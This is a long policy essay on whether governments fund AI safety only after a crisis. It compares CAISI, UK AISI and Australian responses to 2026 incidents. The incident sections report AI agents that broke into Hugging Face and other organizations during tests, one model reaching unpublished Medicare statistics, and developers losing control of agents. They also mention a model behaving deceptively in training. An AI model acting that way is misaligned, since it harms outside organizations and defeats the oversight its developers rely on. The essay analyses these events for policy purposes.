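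The eightfold figure better reflects what the two governments have decided to spend, because a loan does not raise CAISI's base budget. The sixfold figure is closer to what the two could actually use in 2026. The British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one, so relative to national income, Britain spends roughly fifty to sixty times as much on its institute as the United States does.

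Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. In mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American AI company, published safety documents for their new models. The documents listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI.

Money is only part of the explanation. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI has some highly regarded technical staff but little political protection. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

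### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little or no human direction) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that it had lost control of them during a test. About ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations, also during tests.

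In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI model had accessed unpublished statistics held by Medicare, the country's health insurance system. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

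These incidents fit Birkland's definition better than ChatGPT did, because they were sudden, had identifiable victims, and suggested that a more capable system could do much more damage. But they were mild compared with the anthrax letters or COVID-19. Nobody died, and the Australian government said the intruder had not obtained any personal information.

Several incidents happened within a few months, so it will be hard to credit any one of them with a later budget decision. Governments also often learned of an incident long after it happened, so the timing test has to start from the date of disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model entered the Medicare system on 18 June, that OpenAI discovered this in August, and that the company told the Australian government on 10 September.

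The Australian government created an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee the design of national standards. Ministers did not hear about the June Medicare breach until September, so the breach did not lead to the new office, even though it happened the month before.

### A $100 million proposal that came before the breach

Congress was already discussing a larger budget for CAISI when OpenAI made its disclosure. On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would make CAISI permanent in law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

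Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered, but then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He said nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the change to endanger the bill. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer there was also a more practical reason, a procedural rule that kept the committee from authorizing more than the ceiling set by House appropriators, which was $20 million for CAISI.

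Before the amendment, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already put the same $100 million in a draft of a much broader AI bill. That draft ran into trouble because it would have overridden many state AI laws, and most Democrats opposed that.

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, the science committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser. Obernolte told him the breach "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources." He said the government has trouble hiring people who can test advanced models because private companies pay far more, and that he wanted experts to work for the government for limited periods.

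In Kingdon's terms, Obernolte was a policy entrepreneur trying to use an open window. But he asked for the same amount he had wanted a month earlier. The breach gave him a better argument for an existing proposal, much as the Jupiter comet gave George Brown one for the asteroid search. Kratsios's answer was friendly, but in FedScoop's account he did not name a sum or promise to request one.

The administration had money for other work on AI. On the day of the hearing, it pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in government-backed research, although federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times CAISI's yearly appropriation, but the yearly ratio would be smaller if the pledge covers several years.

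H.R. 9363 would not give CAISI any money even if it became law unchanged, because it only authorizes funding. If appropriators provided the full $20 million, CAISI would have twice its current appropriation but still about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, told Transformer that the center could then do what it already does "a little bit better, and a little bit more."

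A legal mandate would still make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, and that security might help CAISI recruit. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI needs more money and authority, and whether it should leave NIST.

### What Congress did after July

Members of Congress paid more attention to AI testing after the breach, and in August they began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up in September the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI by Trahan and Obernolte. In response to the breach, he wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

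*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one. These changes mainly concern what companies must do, and although they could give a government testing center more work, they would not by themselves pay for it.

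More than two dozen House members from both parties also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its founders want it to use members' contacts to find out quickly what happened when an AI system malfunctions, and then advise Congress. It could produce bills, but a caucus cannot appropriate money.

On 8 November, almost sixteen weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Associated Press reported that the center's budget was still $10 million a year. Its second director of the year had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center was still not publishing its assessments. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

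Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the President could bring the center more money. Both could be right, since a president may be more willing to fund an office he controls.

The country's dependence on private testers may also have reduced the pressure to fund CAISI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted private evaluation firms as a check on their companies' safety work. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that this leaves government evaluators with an "unclear mission." The private firms can do useful tests without waiting for Congress, but they depend on AI companies that can limit their access or stop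 using them.

### The FY2027 budget

Congress had at least two chances to raise CAISI's budget after the breach without passing a separate emergency law. The first was the stopgap law that President Trump signed on 2 September, six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which funds the government from 1 October to 11 December 2026. It mostly continues the previous year's funding levels, according to Congressional Research Service figures in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Congress can make exceptions in such a law, but the $10 million figure that the Associated Press reported two months later suggests that it made none for CAISI.

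The other chance is the regular bill for FY2027, which Congress had not finished by the end of November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November, so senators had plenty of time to consider the incidents. The committee's Republican majority also published a summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which mentions AI only in a list of fields in which the country should stay ahead. The summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate figure for the testing center.

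This omission doesn't show that senators rejected an increase, because a two-page summary would probably leave out such a small item. Congress set the center's FY2026 amount in the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law. At most, the omission suggests the committee did not consider AI testing worth highlighting in the summary. The lower total for NIST, which received $1.85 billion in FY2026, also doesn't show what would happen to the center, because much of the agency's budget pays for unrelated work and local projects.

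The bill also had yet to pass Congress. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) noted that in mid-November Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, had not said whether or when the committee would debate its bills. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described the wider budget talks on 20 November as stalled and a government shutdown as increasingly possible. The two parties were hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending, and some Democrats wanted to use the next stopgap funding bill to end the war in Iran.

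A small program can get stuck behind disputes of this size, as PAHPA's renewal did in December 2024. Several leading Democrats wanted another stopgap that would last into early 2027, when their party takes control of both chambers. This could delay a higher budget for the center by some months, but it could also help if the new majority wants to spend more on testing. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, although many may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills. Any bill, including H.R. 9363, that Congress has not passed before the new Congress begins in January has to start again.

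Another shock in November shows how quickly an administration can ask for money. Technical problems with the air traffic control system grounded flights across the country, and by the following week the transportation secretary had asked Congress for $50.1 billion in emergency funding to overhaul the system. This, too, was an existing plan, since the overhaul was already under way. Members of both parties asked what had happened to the billions they had already provided, and Steptoe did not expect the money in a year-end bill. No comparable emergency request for AI testing has become public.

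### Company pauses, the White House accord and state laws

The companies acted before Congress did. On 18 August, four weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause of training and testing in which its most capable models used outside tools.

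Company managers can order a pause in a day and end it without asking anyone. The pauses were a quick reaction to the incidents but left no public agency better able to check whether it was safe to resume.

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing." By November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate to do the monitoring, but it would need more staff.

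Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. The Associated Press gives no budget for the force, and existing agencies could be supplying its staff. The AP reports that Trump's series of policy changes followed the September resignation of an Anthropic engineer who had warned about the dangers of AI. The resignation may have prompted the accord and the force, and its timing fits better than that of the Hugging Face breach, though the breach may be why so many people listened to the engineer.

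State governments had also moved ahead of Congress, but not because of these incidents. California's governor signed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one that December. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it was signed before the events of 2026.

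### New money in Britain

Britain is the clearest case of new public money after the incidents. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million" for UK AISI on 24 October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The annual Budget confirmed the sum four days later. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

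| Program | New money (£ million) | Main purpose | Earlier plan |
|---|---:|---|---|
| UK AISI | 120 | testing advanced AI and studying its risks | existing institute |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | responding to rogue AI agents | none known |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | none known |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks | announced in May 2026 |
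| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | finding weaknesses in important computer systems | none known |

*Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security, which matches the sum of every program in the table except the agentic unit. Much of this money is for using AI to protect the country or for protecting it against people who use AI. Only UK AISI and the agentic unit deal directly with what advanced AI systems might do on their own, and together they receive £160 million.

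The Treasury did not say in its announcement how long the £120 million has to last, so it is unclear how much UK AISI's yearly budget will rise. Over three years, the money would add £40 million a year to the institute's current £60–70 million, an increase of about 60%. Over five years, it would add £24 million a year, an increase of a little over a third. The increase would be smaller if some of the institute's existing funding runs out in the meantime.

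The timing of the money is consistent with a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but its causes are less clear. The Straits Times links it to growing concern about those incidents, while the Treasury's announcement refers more generally to cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats." The institute also had support from industry, since techUK had asked for more UK AISI funding in its submission before the Budget. This was also John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, and as a former defence secretary he might have favored security spending anyway.

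The National Cyber Security Centre first announced the Cyber Shield in May 2026, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), so the summer's incidents may have helped it get funding but did not prompt it. The alarm over PHP came two days before the Treasury's announcement, probably too late to influence any of the amounts. The agentic unit is the most likely to be a response to the summer's incidents, because its job is to deal with rogue agents, and it would have been harder to justify before OpenAI lost control of some.

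The companies involved in the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also contributing to the British package. They will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits will benefit the lab, but they are not equivalent to £200 million in public money because the companies set the price of their own services.

Britain probably moved faster than the United States because its government can normally count on its majority in Parliament to approve a Budget, the incidents happened to come a few months before one, and UK AISI was ready to use the money. UK AISI already had a large staff and a close relationship with the prime minister's office, while CAISI had lost two directors in a few months.

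No comparable new sum from the European Union for testing advanced AI had come to light by the end of November.

### A regulator for Australia

The Medicare breach led to calls for more money and staff for Australia's new AI Safety Institute and its Office of AI. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November, two months after OpenAI notified the government. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Companies would have to report security incidents, and the regulator could impose large fines. The government was also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm from AI.

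The regulator is more strongly linked to a particular incident than anything in the American or British response. It followed from a review of the breach, and in September one expert had complained that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models." The Office of AI was already working on standards, so the breach didn't prompt them, but it probably helped give them legal force.

News reports of the announcement did not give the regulator's budget. Fees may cover some of its costs, but it will need skilled staff from the start, and CAISI's experience suggests that such staff are hard to hire. Until Australia sets a budget, its response is closer to an American authorization than to an appropriation.

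### How the responses compare so far

The table counts weeks from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. For Australia, a fairer starting date is 10 September, when the government learned of its own breach.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Weeks | New public money |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 22 July | White House science adviser says CAISI could use more resources | less than 1 | none |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 4 | none |
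| 2 September | US stopgap law | 6 | apparently none for CAISI |
| 29 September | White House accord | 10 | none announced |
| 24 October | British AI package | 14 | £120 million for UK AISI, plus other programs |
| 10 November | Australia announces a regulator | 16 | no figure announced |
| 12 November | Senate's draft spending bill | 16 | no figure for the center in the committee's summary |

Given the federal budget calendar, a few months is too short a time to judge the American response. The White House sent Congress its FY2027 request before the incidents, and the first budget agencies can plan from the start with the incidents in mind is for FY2029, which begins in October 2028.

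Congress has responded much more slowly to the AI incidents than it did to the anthrax letters and the start of COVID-19, but those two events killed people. The asteroid search got its budget increase almost a year after the Chelyabinsk meteor. Four months without new money for CAISSI is therefore weak evidence that Congress will not provide any.

The White House's FY2028 budget request, due on 1 February 2027, will be the first since the incidents. It will show whether Kratsios's support for more resources has led to a proposal for a specific amount.

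## Will AI safety funding wait for a comparable shock?

By the end of November 2026, the summer's AI incidents had led to new public money for AI safety in Britain but apparently none in the United States. People who want larger safety budgets disagree about whether governments will need a worse incident before they pay, and whether one would help.

Some people expect governments to spend large sums on AI safety only after a shock, and want plans ready for it. Others think a shock clear enough to be useful may never come, or may come too late. Advocates may also be able to persuade governments without a shock, since some governments have already funded AI safety.

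### Planning for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, makes a detailed case for preparing now, though it is about international rules rather than budgets. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through treaties, that China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models, and that many other countries fear losing access to the technology. Rapid progress may therefore become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

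Chatham House does not want a crisis, and it warns that one would not guarantee good policy. It recommends that governments draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that negotiators can adapt to whatever happens. For example, American officials had drafted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, years before countries agreed on one in 2016. Chatham House also wants AI safety institutes to have stable funding and a formal role in crises, and it wants governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under conditions set beforehand.

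The same approach could work for funding. A reserve for AI incidents, like the one the CDC has for epidemics, would avoid some of the delays of the federal budget process.

Some American organizations have already written plans. Eight months before the Hugging Face breach, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) called for contingency plans for AI emergencies and adequate funding for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published 23 recommendations on AI systems that do AI research.

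*You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a memo from early 2026, argues that every AI policy organization should list the specific tasks it would carry out in the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update the list twice a year. The memo's reasoning is that officials have no time to think during a crisis, so they use what they already know. Its title refers to the weeks before COVID-19 dominated American politics. The memo acknowledges that an organization that declares a crisis too early could damage everyone else's credibility.

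The author later heard that plans inspired by the memo had helped people respond to the Hugging Face breach. This evidence is second-hand, and even if the plans did help, CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year in November.

One reader of the memo asked whether the moment for action had already come. Another replied that they might never have seen a real opening in the United States in their lifetime, and noted that the New Deal came three and a half years after the stock market crash of 1929. The asteroid search got its first clear budget increase about as long after a comet hit Jupiter. Advocates may therefore need to keep campaigning for years after a shock, as well as have a plan for the first week.

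In the earlier episodes, a willing agency mattered more than a detailed plan. If AI is similar, a testing center with experienced staff and a secure legal position is better preparation than another list of recommendations.

### Why a useful shock may never come

*Will there be warning shots?* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The supplement argues that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to react. A disaster that people survive would probably come from a much weaker system, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that the world needed better AI for pandemic defense.

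The supplement cites COVID-19. Many experts thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. Governments could have banned the most dangerous virus research because of that possibility, even without proof, but in August 2025 such research was still continuing in much of the world.

The supplement also gives an example of a shock that officials used for a purpose barely related to it. Some members of the US government wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before 11 September 2001 and used the attacks to make their case. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one.

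Other critics think a shock could fail for more ordinary political reasons. Anton Leicht argues in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near misses carry very little political weight. A company might catch a dangerous model before release, or a suspicious supplier might refuse to ship a pathogen ordered by an AI agent. Such incidents would be useful in presentations but would rarely reach the national news. Safeguards could also prevent most small harms but fail against a skilled and determined group, so the first visible disaster could be large.

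Leicht also worries that investigators will trace harm to AI too late. After a cyberattack, people would first notice failing computers and power cuts, and only later ask how the attackers had become so capable. By then the government might have responded with new cybersecurity rules and moved on. He therefore wants policy organizations to invest in ways to identify AI's role quickly.

His third concern is that the first big shock will set the terms of later debate. If it involves a faked video or a wave of layoffs, platform regulators, employers and unions may dominate the discussion, and politicians will take positions that are hard to change. A later event more relevant to advanced AI would then have less influence.

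Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people need to understand the danger before a disaster happens. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power failure and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators establish the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

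In her view, an event works as a warning if people already know that it would be evidence of danger, can recognize it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT had this effect on her. She knew enough about linguistics to be astonished that a computer could hold a conversation, and she changed careers within months. By contrast, she says, when an Anthropic experiment found a model behaving deceptively during training, AI safety researchers argued about what this meant, although they had long agreed that such behavior would be a reason to stop.

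In a comment on her essay, a reader quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, someone else can see the same event as a minor bug that engineers have already fixed.

Even a terrible event with an obvious cause may not change politicians' positions. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) measured how permissive or restrictive individual state legislators were on guns and found that mass shootings did not, on average, disrupt the division between the parties. One California legislator told the researchers that party leaders had threatened a million-dollar penalty for each tweet that departed from the party line. AI policy does not yet have such firm party lines, but if they form, an AI disaster might also fail to change legislators' positions.

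### Can governments pay without a disaster?

The British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023, before any AI disaster, though some people would call ChatGPT's release a shock. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers should treat product launches, as well as disasters, as events that focus public attention.

Whether governments need a shock before they fund AI safety depends partly on what counts as a shock. If any surprising new product counts, AI safety money will nearly always follow one, and the claim that governments need a shock is uninformative. If only serious harm counts, the claim is false, at least for sums of around £100 million, because Britain has already committed that much without such harm.

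Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treats Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a warning the US government can act on now. It recommends hiring technical experts and standardizing tests, especially for models that anyone can download. Otherwise, it says, another sudden jump in AI abilities could lead to a hasty crackdown or leave officials with no choice but to accept what the new model can do.

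The November 2026 elections may provide another route to funding. Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if those rules slowed development. Such support would help AI safety avoid a deadlock like the one over guns, but people who want rules may not care about a testing center's budget.

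Wiblin doubts that Congress can easily pass a strong AI law, because President Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

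Money may be easier to get than regulation. Wiblin points to bills that Congress has to pass, which include the yearly appropriations. Few presidents would shut down the government over an extra $90 million for a testing center, which would bring its budget to the $100 million Obernolte proposed. But negotiators can also drop a small item when they shorten a large bill, as they did with PAHPA's renewal in December 2024.

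### Eight conditions for a useful shock

In 2026, writers who support a halt to superintelligence development set out eight conditions for a shock that would lead to effective action:

- It is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for governments to respond.
- It makes a strong emotional impression.
- It happens suddenly, so people do not gradually get used to it.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
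- People attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible.
- It produces a backlash against AI development rather than enthusiasm for more.
- A suitable policy response is available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

They did not judge individual scenarios on the last condition, because it depends more on what advocates have prepared than on the event. The table summarizes their views on two commonly discussed scenarios.

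| Condition | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-aided cyberattack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and early enough | plausible, but governments might be too busy with the pandemic to act on AI | plausible, though defenders with early access to strong AI might fix weaknesses first |
| Strong impression | yes | yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | yes | doubtful, because people may get used to smaller attacks |
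| Unexpected | yes | doubtful, unless the damage or AI's role is extraordinary |
| Attributed to AI | doubtful, because the origin may be impossible to establish | fairly likely |
| Backlash against AI | unlikely, because AI would help fight the disease | unlikely at first, because people would want AI for defense |

Two cyberattacks that made little use of AI show how much visible disruption matters. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's control systems, but the company stopped deliveries, and drivers lined up for gasoline.

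The writers are more confident than Leicht that people would notice AI's role in a cyberattack. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, because the companies involved had records of what their models had done. If criminals ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no company would have such records.

The writers conclude that there may well be no shock that produces an adequate response. With so many conditions to meet, this conclusion is hard to avoid. An event with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all. The real figure would be higher if some conditions tend to occur together, as suddenness and surprise probably do. An adequate response would also be more likely if an event didn't have to meet all eight.

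### Testing the conditions on past events

The comet that hit Jupiter in 1994 met several of these conditions. The collision was spectacular, nobody disputed what had happened, and scientists had a search plan ready. But astronomers had predicted it more than a year earlier, and nobody was to blame. It still led the House science committee to set a goal and a deadline for the asteroid search. So a shock can lead to a mandate without meeting every condition, although the funding took almost four more years to arrive.

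The comet also suggests that Leicht somewhat understates what near misses can do. Even the asteroid that passed Earth in 1989 led Congress to order a study. He has a better case on larger budgets. The alarm over 2024 YR4, for example, had no clear effect on NASA's funding. Britain's new AI funding is the best evidence against him, because it followed incidents in which nobody died.

The anthrax letters were sudden and frightening, and investigators soon knew that someone had used a biological weapon. The attack therefore met the conditions for expecting a strong response, and Congress provided billions. But the FBI did not name its suspect until 2008, and the government funded far more work on dangerous germs, with no general backlash against such work.

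A rough attribution can therefore be enough to secure funding. Congress did not need to know who had sent the anthrax before it paid for vaccines. After an AI-aided attack, it might fund defenses before investigators knew which model the attackers had used. Precise attribution would matter more for deciding which company should change its practices.

The condition about backlash fits budgets poorly because the paper mainly argues for restraining AI development. Public anger may help restrain a technology, but a government can also fund safety because it favors the technology and wants people to trust it. Anger can even hurt a safety agency, as it hurt the CDC after COVID-19.

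COVID-19 killed over a million Americans, yet the lasting increases in preparedness budgets were small. The paper acknowledges that the pandemic did not lead to adequate preparation. Its condition about attribution helps explain why governments did not restrict risky virus research, since nobody could settle where the virus came from. That condition does not explain the lack of money for vaccines and local health departments, which would be useful whatever the origin of the next pandemic. The paper's list of conditions also leaves out party conflict, fatigue, and public support that lasts for years.

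The comet case supports a weaker version of Elmore's claim. No government or astronomer was ready to treat the Tunguska explosion as a warning in 1908, but by 1994 a few scientists and members of Congress were ready to treat the comet's impact on Jupiter as one. A year before that impact, most of the public had not heard of the proposed search, so a small, well-placed group seems to have been enough to get an instruction from Congress. A large and lasting budget may require the wider understanding that Elmore wants.

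Leicht's concern about the first shock only partly fits biodefense. The programs that followed the anthrax letters kept their emphasis on detection and treatment, but later events broadened them to cover natural epidemics. A later AI shock could also give an existing program a new purpose, though it might not change how the program divides its money.

### What would the money buy?

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody. Most Americans were vaguely aware that the Soviets had hydrogen bombs and had tested a long-range missile that August, but the satellite made the threat much more vivid.

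The case for more federal spending on science predated Sputnik. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, recommended a national research foundation with a first-year budget of $33.5 million. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 but gave it only $3.5 million for its first full year. Its budget grew during the 1950s, then roughly tripled within two years of Sputnik. In 1958 Congress also created NASA and passed a law to fund science, mathematics and foreign language education.

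Sputnik led to much larger budgets, but the money was for competing with the Soviet Union. The United States built more rockets and trained more scientists and engineers. If a Chinese AI system suddenly outperformed every American one, Congress might respond the same way. Some of the money could go to security and testing, but most would probably go to faster AI development.

Even a shock that makes AI look more dangerous could have this effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors in a winner-takes-all race to build AI as capable as people. A disaster would harm both equally, whoever caused it, so in the model greater expected harm does not change the pressure to be first.

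A simplified example shows why. Suppose the winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. Whoever wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out the gain and inflicts a loss of *D* on each competitor. The expected value of winning is 90 − 0.1*D*, and the expected value of losing is −0.1*D*. Winning is better by 90, however large *D* is.

Suppose each competitor thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 15% chance. If *D* is the expected cost of a disaster, winning is worth 95 − 0.05*D* and losing is worth −0.15*D*, a difference of 95 + 0.1*D*. If a warning raises *D* from 100 to 1,000, the advantage of winning rises from 105 to 195. The warning gives each competitor more reason to race because each thinks its own system is safer.

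The example leaves out the possibility that both sides agree to stop. The paper accepts that a severe enough warning could change the race if it led governments to impose liability or similar measures. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 also show that companies sometimes slow down after a frightening incident, at least for a few weeks.

Perhaps the most likely result is funding to defend against a repeat of the last incident. Only about 2% of the biodefense funding that followed the anthrax letters went to prevention, and much of Britain's new AI security funding is for defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats.

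The United States already has a much larger agency for cyber defense than for AI testing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Senate appropriators proposed giving the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about $2.68 billion for FY2027. That is about 268 times CAISI's FY2026 appropriation, though most of CISA's work has nothing to do with advanced AI. CISA would be a natural place for Congress to send money after an attack on hospitals or power companies.

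Better cyber defense would be useful, including against AI agents that escape human control, but it would not help anyone determine whether the next model was likely to deceive its developers. A reader of the February 2020 memo worries that a wave of AI-aided hacking would lead politicians to ban models that anyone can download, and would draw attention away from AI systems with harmful goals of their own.

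An incident in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes is more likely to bring funding for testing and containment. Britain's new unit for rogue agents is a small example. The kind of shock may therefore affect funding as much as its size does.

### What would waiting cost?

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic gave a longer doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

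The asteroid search waited about one year for new money after Chelyabinsk and about four years after the Jupiter comet. If task length doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in one year and 4,096-fold in four. It would double between six and seven times from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 to the start of FY2029, the first fiscal year whose US budget can fully reflect the incidents.

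| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in four years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 89 days | 17 times | about 87,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 4,096 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 116 times |

The seven-month figure is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. The difference between the rows shows how unreliable a four-year projection is. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, the four-month trend would reach 128 hours after one year, or a little over three working weeks. After four years it would reach about 65,500 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and it is unclear what a single task of that length would be.

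The trend may also slow. Companies could run short of money, electricity or useful training data, and longer tasks may become harder in ways that results on shorter ones do not predict. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Most of its tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable for important work.

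A system that can work for three weeks is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous as one that can work for two days, but delay could make testing much more expensive. Suppose a center needs 50 test tasks and pays three experts $100 an hour each to do every task for comparison. At 16 hours per task, this costs $240,000. At 128 hours, it costs $1.92 million, almost a fifth of CAISI's yearly appropriation. After four years on the same trend, it would cost nearly $1 billion, so testers would need a different method long before then.

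Waiting to fund the asteroid search did less harm, because the yearly chance of an impact stayed about the same and better electronic detectors made the search cheaper. AI could also make AI testing cheaper by doing some of the work, if testers can trust the results. A test that a center pays for early may also become obsolete before it is much use. The argument for early funding is therefore strongest for things that take years to build and remain useful as models change, such as experienced staff, secure computers and legal access to companies' systems.

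### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI companies can pay for some safety work themselves. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a company whose product harms its customers can lose business and face lawsuits. By contrast, no industry made money from asteroids, and drug companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine without a government contract.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite $110 billion in private AI investment in the United States. If companies spent 1% of that on safety, they would spend $1.1 billion, or 110 times CAISI's yearly appropriation. Comparing only public budgets may therefore greatly understate how much society spends on AI safety.

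But companies choose what they study and publish, and they have less reason to pay for protection against harm that falls on other people. Chatham House notes that companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government needs its own experts to check what companies tell it, even if the companies' safety teams are much larger. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research.

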